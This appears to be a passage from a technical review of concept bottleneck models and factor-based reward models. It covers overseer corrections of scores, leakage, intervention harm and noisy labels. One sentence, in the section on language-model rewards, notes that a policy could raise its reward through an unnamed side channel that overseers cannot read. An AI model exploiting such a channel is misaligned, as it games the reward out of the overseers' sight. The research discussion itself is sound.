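Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections on a much larger scale. Their classifier represents the image and each class name by the same list of concepts and picks the class whose concepts best match the image. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, raising the value of every concept labelled as present in the image increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. This corrected 41.08% of the errors but made 2.67% of the correct predictions wrong, a net gain of 2,660 correct predictions. On the birds, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, but 9.92% of the correct predictions became wrong.

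This procedure adds a fixed amount to a score instead of replacing it, as an override would. The amount was half of δ, the 90th percentile of positive concept scores. Adding the full δ gave 84.69% on ImageNet, and adding twice δ gave 77.26%, which is worse than no correction. Replacing all the scores with the labels did far more harm.

The source of the labels also weakens the result. Shi and colleagues used models instead of human annotators. A language model listed typical concepts for each class, and an object detector searched each image only for the concepts listed under its true class. The labels therefore reveal a good deal about the right answer. In a separate analysis, deleting every concept that was not on the true class's list, without correcting any values, raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. Most of the 5.3-point gain from the corrections could therefore come from this hint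 about the class. Assigning the labels to the wrong concepts removed the gain on ImageNet and cut accuracy on the birds to 53.54%. That shows that the named concepts line up with the values inside the model, but it does not rule out the hint as the source of the gain, because shuffling the labels destroys the hint too.

In reinforcement learning, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an earlier decision: which concepts a model should have in the first place. Their agents play simple games by turning the state of the game into yes-or-no concepts and choosing an action from those. A concept is worth having if the agent would otherwise confuse two states that call for different actions. To measure how different two states s and s′ are, they use

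D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Their algorithm picks a limited number of concepts so that states which look the same to the agent differ as little as possible by this measure.

They then weakened the agents and corrected a random half of the concepts. The agents with the selected concepts earned the most reward in all four games. Their lead over the next best way of choosing concepts was 87% in a game about finding a key and opening a door, 40% in balancing a pole, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. These agents were also ahead before any correction, so the comparison does not isolate how much the choice of concepts added to the benefit of correcting. Unlike overrides of a reward, these corrections changed what the agent did next, but the same selection principle should still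 apply to reward factors. A factor is worth including if, without it, two answers that deserve different rewards would get the same one. If a factor doesn't separate any such answers, checking its scores wastes the reviewer's time, however uncertain the scores are.

The usual test data are themselves a problem. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 of them used CUB. They fault its labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective, and point out that correcting a bird attribute has no clear practical purpose. As an alternative, they generate tasks in which the true rule is known. In one, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. In the other, it checks Sudoku boards against 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold, so if the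 model gets each concept wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it rejects a valid board with probability

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷.

An error rate of 1% per concept causes about 24% of valid boards to be rejected. A reward that an answer earns only by meeting every criterion would be just as sensitive to scoring errors, and overriding a single score could restore or remove the whole reward.

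They also propose a measure that charges for the reviewer's effort. The model decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a human, and its accuracy on the cases it decides must meet a fixed target. Then

work saved = share of cases the model decides − average share of concepts a human checks.

Suppose corrections raise the share of cases the model decides from 20% to 40%. If people check 8% of the concepts to achieve this, the work saved rises from 20% to 32%. If they have to check 25%, it falls to 15%, which is worse than making no corrections. This measure suits rubrics well, because Skirzyński and colleagues count a system as a concept bottleneck if a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. However, the accuracy target requires a known right answer, which a reward lacks.

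### Which factor labels to buy for a reward model

In the closest experiment with a reward model, Laguna and colleagues tested which factor labels to acquire when labelling everything is too expensive. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 language models. In place of human annotators, GPT-4o rated each pair of answers on every factor from 0 (the first answer is clearly better) to 1 (the second is clearly better).

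The experiment treated these labels as unknown at the start. In each round, a selection rule picked 320 combinations of an answer pair and a factor, the reward model received those labels, and Laguna and colleagues retrained it. They compared four rules. One picked at random. Another picked the combinations with the highest variance, which means the ones where the model was least certain how far apart the two answers were on that factor. The third adapted Chauhan and colleagues' rule and added influence to uncertainty:

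priority = |Δr − Δr⁽ᵏ⁾| + 0.1 × variance.

Δr is the difference in reward between the two answers, and Δr⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same difference after setting factor k to a fixed high or low value.

The fourth rule was expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would teach the model. In its standard form it is

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the averages run over versions of the model that all fit the labels so far. (The formula in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would rank the least informative labels first.) Suppose that the model gives a 50% chance that answer A is the more honest of two. If every plausible version of the model says 50%, the answers are probably about equally honest, and another label would teach it nothing. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the versions say 90% and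 the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is right. The gain is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Ranking by the entropy of the average prediction alone would treat the two cases as equal.

Picking by expected information gain improved the accuracy of the factor scores fastest over five repetitions, and the rule adapted from Chauhan and colleagues came second. Picking by variance made little difference, whereas on the birds, uncertainty alone had worked very well. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of overrides and training labels. Correcting an uncertain score can help even if the case is ambiguous and the model learns nothing from it. A team that wants both benefits from the same human judgements may therefore have to compromise on which scores it checks.

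The rule had little effect on how well the reward model predicted which answer was preferred. More accurate factor scores did not lead to more accurate rewards, even though the preferences in this dataset are a sum of GPT-4o's own factor labels. In a second run, Laguna and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 as the underlying language model. Llama 3 had probably seen UltraFeedback in training, and extra labels then brought little or no improvement. The experiment did not test how overriding an answer's factor scores changes its reward.

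### Ranking factors by weight, doubt and time

When the reward is a weighted sum, choosing which scores to override takes only a short calculation. If the error in a score on factor k has a standard deviation of σ_k, correcting the score typically moves the reward by w_k σ_k, where w_k is the factor's weight. The example below uses the earlier weights, 0.4 for factuality and 0.3 each for harmlessness and honesty, with assumed uncertainties and checking times.

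| Factor | Weight | Uncertainty | Weight × uncertainty | Minutes to check | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 10 | 0.0080 |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.0300 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2 | 0.0075 |

Ranked by expected change in reward, factuality comes first by a wide margin. Ranked by expected change per minute of the reviewer's time, harmlessness comes first, and factuality is barely ahead of honesty. In ten minutes, a reviewer can check the factuality of one answer and expect to change its reward by about 0.08, or check the harmlessness of ten answers and expect to change their rewards by about 0.30 in total. Checking times could easily matter this much in practice. In Shin and colleagues' bird data, ranking by expected change tended to pick the attributes that took annotators longest.

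Dividing by time treats ten small corrections as worth the same as one large correction of the same total size, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose again that answer A leads answer B by 0.20. Correcting A's harmlessness score reverses the order only if that score is too high by more than 0.67, which is almost seven standard deviations and practically impossible. A's factuality score has to be too high by more than 0.50, or 2.5 standard deviations, which happens about 0.6% of the time if errors follow a normal distribution.

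When one answer leads another by 0.05, a one-minute harmlessness check reverses their order about 5% of the time. A ten-minute factuality check does so about 27% of the time, or 2.7% per minute. The two checks are equally effective per minute at a lead of about 0.06. Quick checks are therefore the better choice when answers are nearly tied, but overturning a clear but undeserved lead takes the slow check. Group-based training also responds to the size of rewards, so corrections that leave the order unchanged still have some effect.

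### What oracle corrections cannot show

The original labels in CUB are noisy, so Koh and colleagues and many later teams give every bird the majority value for its species, whatever its own photograph shows. An oracle correction therefore reveals information about the species, which is what the model has to predict, so correcting every value brings the error down to zero. When Shin and colleagues left out the majority vote, neither random nor uncertainty-ranked corrections reduced the error.

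In their example, most photographs of the black tern show black underparts and a few show white ones, but after the vote the record has "black" for all of them. A careful person who looked at one of those few photographs would enter "white". The experiment would count that as a mistake, and it could make the classifier name the wrong species. The simulated gains therefore depend partly on values that an honest observer would not enter.

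An oracle also knows the truth without having to find it. The ranking example assumes that ten minutes of checking produces a correct factuality score. A real reviewer may still be unsure after ten minutes, or may accept a plausible falsehood, and people may make the most mistakes on the checks with the largest expected change. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes. Some selection rules allow for expert error, but they need error rates measured on real people.

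Running the missing override test on Laguna and colleagues' data would not avoid these problems. A program could replace the reward model's factor scores with GPT-4o's labels and count how often the reward then agrees with the recorded preference. Agreement would probably rise, but the preferences are a fixed combination of those same labels, so the corrections would supply the answer, as with the birds. A fair test needs preferences from people who judged the answers as a whole, and factor values from someone who did not know which answer those people preferred.

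## When a true value makes the result worse

Overriding a factor's score with its true value can make the reward less accurate. Suppose a reward has two factors, honesty and factuality, each with a weight of 0.5. For one answer, the scorer puts honesty 0.3 too high and factuality 0.3 too low. The errors cancel, so the reward is correct. If an overseer then replaces only the honesty score with its true value, the reward falls by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, leaving it 0.15 too low.

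The overseer did nothing wrong. Correcting the factuality score as well would have restored the original reward, but someone looking for undeserved credit has little reason to examine a score that is too low.

### How often errors cancel

Write e_k for the error in the score on factor k, meaning the score minus the true value. The error in a weighted-sum reward is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_K e_K,

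and an override removes one term. The reward gets worse if that term has the opposite sign to E, or if it has the same sign but is more than twice as large as E.

For a rough idea of how often this happens, suppose that all factors have equal weights and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread. With two factors, correcting one of them halves the expected squared error of the reward, yet it makes the reward worse for about 35% of answers. With ten factors, the result depends on how many the overseer corrects:

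| Factors corrected, out of ten | Expected squared error that remains | Answers whose reward gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| 9 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Every correction is worth the same on average, but a lone correction is only slightly more likely to make a given answer's reward more accurate than less accurate. This is another reason to review whole answers instead of scattered scores. A lone correction is more likely to help with the highest-scoring answers, whose rewards tend to be too high. When a reward is too high, lowering an overstated factor makes the reward less accurate only if the cut exceeds twice the reward's total error.

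Real errors are rarely independent. Raters of all kinds show a halo effect, in which a general impression influences their judgement of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, puts the average correlation due to halo at 0.264, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49. If two factors' errors had that correlation, correcting one would worsen the reward for about 29% of answers, compared with 35% if the errors were independent. The raw correlations between the judges' trait scores were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, but mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. Developers therefore cannot infer the correlation of errors from the scores alone.

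In the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judge rates one criterion at a time to avoid halo. If this works, the errors become more independent, so more of them cancel and the total reward becomes more accurate. However, overriding a single score also becomes somewhat more likely to make the total worse by removing an error that was offsetting others.

### When a score carries more than its name

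In the opening example the errors cancel by luck, but training can also make them cancel systematically. Suppose people prefer answers that cite sources and the reward has no factor for sources. If developers fit the scorer to people's preferences as well as to factor labels, it may learn to add 0.1 to the honesty score whenever an answer cites a source. The extra 0.1 makes the honesty score wrong, but it compensates for the missing factor in the reward. An overseer who enters the true honesty value removes that compensation, and correcting all the other factors will not restore it.

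Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept's score reveals more about the final answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

Here Ĉ_i is the score, C_i is the true value, Y is the final answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In inter-concept leakage, the score contains too much information about a different concept.

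Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure task leakage by dividing the excess by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the answer. When people prefer either of two answers equally often, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the honesty scores then reveal 0.35 bits about which answer people prefer, and true honesty would reveal only 0.20, the leakage is 0.15. In their experiments, a classifier sorted news articles with pictures into categories, so the problem also occurs outside pure image models. The concepts it predicted badly leaked the most, and concepts with more task leakage also tended to share more unintended information with one another.

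Their classifier learned the concepts and the categories jointly, so training favors concept scores that also carry any other information useful for predicting the category (leakage). Laguna and colleagues also train their reward model jointly, giving preferences and factor labels equal weight by default. Their ten factors fully determine the preferences in their data, so leakage could do little to improve predictions, though it could help considerably with real human preferences.

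The incentive to leak comes largely from an incomplete factor set. A set of concepts C is incomplete if H(Y | C) > 0, meaning someone who knew every true concept value would still be unsure of the answer. Many concept models compensate with a side channel, unnamed values z that the model computes from the input and passes to the final step along with the concept scores. An override changes a concept score but leaves z unchanged.

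A true value can also make the reward worse if the side channel has learned to offset the scorer's error. Suppose a scorer overrates the honesty of confident-sounding answers by 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the reward at a weight of 0.5. During fitting, the side channel may learn to subtract 0.1 from the reward for these answers. If an overseer then corrects the honesty score, the side channel still subtracts 0.1, so the reward is 0.1 too low. In training, the final step may never have received a true score together with a side channel tuned to a false one.

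### A proof that harmless leakage can still do harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, give this failure a definition. For a set S of concepts, let R_S be the model's average loss after an oracle has corrected exactly those concepts, with the side channel held fixed. The intervention harm of correcting S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

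where R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made things worse. The harm is partial if S leaves out some of the concepts, and endpoint harm if S contains all of them.

Because η is an average over the data, a correction can count as safe and still make many individual cases worse. In the two-factor model above, correcting one factor worsens the reward for 35% of answers, but η is still negative under squared-error loss. It would be positive only if the two errors had a correlation below −0.5.

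Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for leakage to be benign. Sufficiency requires the side channel to contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer and missing from the concepts. Localisation requires the information that a concept gives about the answer to be in that concept's own score. In their Theorem 1, Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, while correcting a concept's score to its true value raises the loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

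The proof uses an example with a known concept C and an omitted factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The scorer gets C wrong with probability p. The side channel z is 1 if the scorer's value differs from U, and 0 otherwise. The final step can then recover U from z and the scorer's value, since U is 1 exactly when those two differ.

If b = 3, C = 1 and U = 1, the right answer is 4. The scorer wrongly gives 0 for C, which differs from U, so z is 1. The final step compares 0 with 1, correctly infers that U is 1, and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. An oracle then corrects the score to 1. The final step compares 1 with the unchanged z of 1, infers that U is 0, and predicts 1, which is off by 3. The correction increases the error because the side channel recorded U relative to the scorer's original mistake, so the final step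 can no longer recover U correctly from the corrected score.

Correction changes the average squared error from p to b²p. With p = 0.1 and b = 3, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and it grows without limit as b increases.

However, increasing b also increases the variance of the outcome Y, which is (1 + b²)/4, so the harm, (b² − 1)p, is always less than 4p times that variance. The example comes close to sufficiency only when p is small. With p = 0.01, the side channel falls 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit it should hold, and the harm stays below 4% of the variance. The theorem shows that benign leakage does not guarantee safe corrections, but it gives no reason to expect large harm from a scorer that is nearly always right.

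### How large the harm was on the birds

Verghese and colleagues then measured the harm on CUB. They chose 80 sets of 50 attributes so that some sets left much more uncertainty about the species than others. For each set they trained three models, each with a 32-value side channel and a linear final step. They corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the loss on the test photographs at every stage.

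The first model in each set of three was not specifically trained to handle corrections, and correcting all 50 attributes raised its loss by 0.0198 on average. The second was also trained, with a penalty written L_int, to perform well when every attribute had its recorded value. Correcting all 50 attributes lowered its loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the correction orders, at least one intermediate stage was worse than no correction.

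The third model added a monotonicity penalty,

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_after − ℓ_before)],

where ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the losses on a training example before and after one further correction. The penalty is zero whenever the correction helps or changes nothing, and the training process samples corrections from every stage, from the first to the last. With both penalties, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. The mean of the largest partial harm fell by 92.6%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

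The harms were tiny. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. If that probability is 50%, an increase of 0.0054 in the loss lowers it to 49.7%, and an increase of 0.0198 lowers it to 49.0%. The 0.0054 figure is the average across models of the increase at the most harmful of some 25,000 intermediate stages. An order counts as harmful if the loss at even one stage is more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. Corrections can therefore be "harmful on 91.2% of paths" and still hardly matter, although a small average can hide larger harms on some photographs and gains on others.

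The benefits were just as small. In the second model, correcting all 50 attributes would raise a 50% probability only to about 50.1%, whereas oracle corrections in earlier bird experiments removed most or all of the error. The difference probably has two causes. First, the side channel draws on CLIP, a strong general-purpose image model, which may already supply most of the information the attributes could add. Second, the recorded values describe each photograph, not the most common value for its species. Shin and colleagues had found no gain from correcting with per-photograph labels, and some of the supposed harm may come from wrong labels.

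Incompleteness modestly increased harm. An increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness went with 0.13 standard deviations more endpoint harm and 0.08 more of the largest partial harm. Verghese and colleagues also ran separate tests on artificial data with five known concepts and two to fifteen hidden ones, where they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either penalty, 84% of orders had a harmful stage. Giving the hidden concepts more influence increased endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the largest partial harm.

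Neither penalty lowered accuracy on the birds, which stayed at about 78%, but the mean squared error of the concept scores rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int and to 0.146 with both penalties. The larger error may be acceptable in a classifier, but an overseer of a reward reads those scores to decide what to correct.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the named concepts will be inaccurate. He trained models on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one trained with L_int and with 500 unnamed values in its side channel identified 73.3%.

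The leaky model still used its concepts sensibly. It predicted them almost as well as the leak-free model, and corrections raised its accuracy. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five bottleneck values with the largest weights. Two separately trained leak-free models shared 4.45. Without L_int, the leaky and leak-free models shared only 2.01.

The two papers disagree less than it may seem. Espinosa Zarlenga, the sole author of the defence of leakage, is one of Verghese's co-authors on the later paper. He had already conceded that benign leakage alone does not make a model correctable, because the outcome also depends on how the final step uses the scores. Theorem 1 proves this. The remaining dispute is whether training with L_int is enough in practice.

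Their experiments cannot settle this, because they measure different things. Espinosa Zarlenga plots accuracy as corrections accumulate, and a change of 0.005 in the loss would hardly show on such a curve. He also uses CUB's majority-vote labels and corrects attributes in groups, whereas Verghese and colleagues correct single attributes with values for the individual photograph. On the birds, he gave L_int a weight of 5 and they gave it a weight of 1. The difference in weight probably matters least, since partial harm persisted on the artificial data, where Verghese and colleagues tried weights of up to 1,000.

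An overseer will usually correct a few scores and leave the rest, so partial harm is the more relevant measure, and L_int does not control it. But on the bird data, the partial harm was far too small to outweigh the 26-percentage-point gain in accuracy. If a harm and gain of these sizes are typical, Espinosa Zarlenga is right to keep the leakage, and adding L_mono looks like a worthwhile precaution.

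Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove the cause of the harm by letting a correction update the side channel too. Their model learns the covariance between concept scores and side-channel values, and a correction shifts each side-channel value in proportion to its covariance with the corrected score. They report that the model is more accurate than earlier ones on incomplete concept sets and that corrections still work. The method would probably not help in the example behind Theorem 1, where the scorer's value and the side channel are statistically independent, so their covariance is zero and a correction would leave the side channel unchanged.

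*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, penalising concept scores for carrying information about the input beyond what the task needs. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of a standard jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7%, so reducing leakage does not always lower accuracy. On a set of animal photographs, the results were mixed. Marcou and colleagues regard the full attribute lists of both datasets as complete, so these results provide little evidence about incomplete lists, where Espinosa Zarlenga expects reducing leakage to lower accuracy.

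### What carries over to language-model rewards

Some of these failures cannot occur if the reward is only a weighted sum of factor scores, with weights that depend only on the prompt. Such a reward has no side channel that could become outdated, and it cannot reproduce the example behind Theorem 1 because a weighted sum cannot reinterpret one input based on another. But correcting a score can still remove an error that was cancelling out another error. If developers trained the scorer on preferences, the correction can also erase useful information that had leaked into the score.

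Espinosa Zarlenga says that leaky models can remain correctable if a correction does not overwrite the values that carry the leaked information. Some image models meet this condition by giving each concept a vector. The condition is hard to meet in a weighted-sum reward because each factor has only a single number, which an override replaces entirely.

Adding a side channel would preserve the information, but the model being trained could then learn to raise its reward through that unnamed part, which an overseer cannot read or correct. The bird experiments do not include this risk. For a reward, it seems safer to find out what is missing and add it as a named factor.

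Rubrics scored by a prompted judge are less prone to leakage, because nobody has fitted the judge's verdicts to the final reward, but their criteria can overlap. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, find that rubrics written by language models often contain redundant criteria, blur separate qualities and leave others out. If two criteria are nearly the same and the judge wrongly credits both, overriding one removes only about half of the undeserved reward.

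Shen and colleagues reduce this double counting by choosing weights with the correlations in mind. They derive an upper limit on how often a weighted rubric picks the wrong answer of two, and the limit falls as the following ratio rises:

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Here μ measures how well each criterion separates the better answer from the worse one, and Σ holds the variances and correlations of the criteria's errors. Since μ is unknown without preference labels, the method estimates the correlations from unlabelled answers and weights the criteria by Σ^(−1/2), which reduces the influence of correlated criteria. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, with equal variances, the correlated pair together counts about 1.5 times as much as the third, instead of twice as much.

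With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights gave 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights set by a language model. This version of JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the gap between 73.3% and 72.4% is about three pairs. The three sets of weights ranked in the same order on a second test with 10,200 pairs (73.7%, 71.2% and 72.6%), which makes the advantage more credible. Better weights limit how much two overlapping factors can distort the reward, but an overseer still has to override both verdicts to remove the error.

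The same experiments suggest that some criteria reward the wrong things, a problem that correct verdicts can't solve. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of the JudgeBench pairs. With rubrics that a language model had written from the prompt alone, it did so in 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. If a criterion favours worse answers, replacing a mistaken verdict on it with the true one moves the reward further from what people want. To filter out such criteria, Shen and colleagues discard any that rate a weak model's answers above a strong model's.

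Even with sensible factors and no leakage, the scale of the scores can cause harm when developers fit the weights to the scorer's output. Suppose two answers have true honesty values of 0.1 and 0.9, but the scorer compresses its range and gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If honesty deserves a weight of 0.3, the second answer should lead by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Fitting to preferences will double the weight to 0.6, which produces the same lead from the compressed scores (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). If an overseer then corrects the first answer's score to its true value of 0.1, this raises the lead to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

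Compositional preference models could have this problem because they fit a regression to a language model's scores, while rubrics with weights fixed in advance do not. It would help to convert a human's "yes" into the 95th percentile of the scorer's predictions for that concept and a "no" into the 5th, as Marcou and colleagues do, because the corrected value then stays within the range that the final step was fitted to.

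Developers can check their own reward for intervention harm before anyone relies on overrides. They need pairs of answers that people have compared as a whole, along with trustworthy factor values for both answers. For each set S of factors, they would replace those scores in both answers and compute the average of

−log σ(r_S(x, y) − r_S(x, y′)),

where y is the answer that people preferred and r_S is the reward after the replacement. Any S that raises this average above its uncorrected level is harmful in Verghese and colleagues' sense. With ten factors there are only 1,024 sets, and recomputing a weighted sum costs almost nothing, so developers could test every one. If correcting honesty alone raises the loss but correcting honesty and factuality together lowers it, reviewers should check those two scores as a pair.

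## Errors in human factor labels and wrong corrections

The corrections so far have all supplied the value on record, but people make mistakes. Their mistakes can affect a reward through wrong labels used to train the scorer or wrong values entered as overrides. If developers later reuse overrides as training labels, a single wrong override can affect rewards both directly and through the scorer.

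### Wrong labels in the training data

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied wrong labels on CUB and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. Before training, they flipped each attribute label from yes to no, or from no to yes, with a fixed probability. In the main experiments they trained the concept predictor and a linear final step separately. On the birds they found:

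| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy before correction | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A model trained with 40% of labels flipped did worse, even with all 112 attributes corrected, than a model trained on clean labels with no corrections. Wrong species labels mattered much less than wrong attribute labels, since flipping attribute labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both.

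Once every concept value is right, the concept predictor no longer affects the answer, so the remaining errors must come from the final step, which also learned its weights from noisy labels. If annotators flip a fraction γ of yes-or-no labels, the labels retain only 1 − 2γ of the real difference between birds that have an attribute and birds that lack it. That is 80% at γ = 0.1 and 20% at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.4, Park and colleagues saw informative attributes lose most of their weight and irrelevant ones gain weight.

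Fitting a reward's weights to noisy factor labels could cause the same damage, and no number of overrides would repair it. Rubrics with weights fixed in advance avoid this problem.

Flipped labels reduced the concept predictor's accuracy much more on some concepts than on others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, as it did for about 23% of concepts. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% on the susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the rest. With 40% flipped, the figures were 39.6% and 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the susceptible concepts included the five with the most influence on the answer.

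Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous and that noise obscures rare attributes. A simple calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose 10% of birds have an attribute and annotators flip 20% of the labels. Annotators would then mark the attribute as present in 26% of photographs, but only 31% of those birds would really have it. Some reward factors probably also depend on rare events, such as an invented source or dangerous advice in an otherwise ordinary answer. Random labelling errors would do the most damage to the labels for these factors, which matter most to an overseer.

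Joint training can hide the damage that wrong labels do to concept predictions. When Park and colleagues trained both parts of the model together with 40% of labels flipped, species accuracy on the birds was 50.1%, compared with 4.0% under separate training, but concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. On the animals, the joint model still named 81.7% correctly with a concept accuracy of 57.4%, not far above chance. Laguna and colleagues also train their reward model jointly, so developers have to test its factor scores separately, because good preference predictions would not prove that the scores measure the factors they are named after.

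### Two remedies and their limits

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for correction. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small disturbance:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε).

Here w stands for the model's weights, L for the training loss and ε for a change to the weights no larger than ρ. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Park and colleagues show that, in a simplified two-layer model, this adds a penalty on large activations and large final-layer weights, which should limit the influence of wrong labels.

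With 20% of bird labels flipped, SAM raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% and accuracy on the susceptible concepts by 3.9 points. With 40% flipped, species accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. SAM helped the bird model even more when the labels were clean (74.3% to 79.0%), so on birds it seems to improve training in general. But on the animal data, the gain grew with label noise, from 1.3 points with clean labels to 4.7 with 40% flipped.

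The other remedy is to correct the most uncertain concepts first, which Shin and colleagues had found effective on clean bird data. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting ten random concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%. Training with SAM as well raised it to 85.1%, so choosing which concepts to correct helped far more than changing the training method. With 40% of labels flipped, the two remedies together reached only 12.4% accuracy after ten corrections.

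The corrections in this test were always right. Uncertainty also tracked susceptibility only among the susceptible concepts, and the proof that uncertainty identifies these concepts assumes that all concepts have about the same weight and that error rises in proportion to uncertainty. Either assumption could fail for reward factors.

### Wrong values entered as overrides

Park and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen concepts with wrong values. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few wrong values, while models trained on noisy labels lost much more. In a linear final step, a wrong value changes each species' total by a fixed amount, so the noisy models are probably more fragile because the right species leads by less. Similarly, a wrong factor score should be more likely to change which of two answers gets the higher reward when the answers are closely matched.

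In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) recruited 89 crowd workers to see what values people would enter. Each worker judged all 28 attribute groups in two CUB photographs, making 4,984 judgements in total. Workers could choose more than one option. For a beak, for example, they could drag one bar to 70% for "dagger-shaped" and another to 30% for a different shape. About half of the photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong.

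Most workers gave reasonable probabilities, and a few gave very poor ones. On average, workers' high probabilities were too high and their low ones too low, and they entered 0 and 100 most often. The reference values were averages over each species, so some apparent mistakes were accurate descriptions of an unusual bird. But Collins and colleagues checked by hand and found real errors too. Sometimes the photograph doesn't show the feature, as when leaves cover the tail and even an ornithologist can only guess its shape.

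When Collins and colleagues used these judgements as overrides, some corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct one wrong. This happened even with a selection rule that approximates the best possible choice of concepts. Models trained on yes-or-no values performed poorly when given probabilities. Training on uncertain labels partly fixed this, but too much uncertainty in training made performance worse.

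Coarse confidence labels are also hard to convert into numbers. CUB's original annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When Collins and colleagues varied the number assigned to "probably", accuracy sometimes changed dramatically. A form that lets reviewers tick "fairly sure" would raise the same question of what number to assign to that answer.

Uncertainty is simpler to handle when the reward is a weighted sum. If a reviewer is justifiably 70% sure that an answer is factual, entering 0.7 makes the reward correct on average. With the earlier factuality weight of 0.4, rounding up to 1 makes the reward 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 too high on average. It makes sense to let reviewers enter probabilities, even for rubric criteria that otherwise take only yes or no.

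### Learning when to ask a fallible expert

Some mistakes are avoidable if people only answer questions on which they are likely to beat the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train for this directly. Each concept predictor has an extra output that means "ask the expert", and so does the final step. Every decision has a cost:

- if the model answers, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one;
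- if the expert answers, the cost is λ plus 1 for a wrong answer, and λ for a right one.

The price of asking, λ, lies between 0 and 1. The total cost is lowest if the model asks whenever

P(expert wrong) + λ < P(model wrong).

This is the break-even rule with a penalty added, applied to each concept of each image. Training cannot minimise these losses directly because they jump between fixed values, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute. It rewards the model for the right answer and for choosing "ask" on examples where the expert was right. They prove that minimising the substitute gives the same solution, provided the predictors share no trainable parameters.

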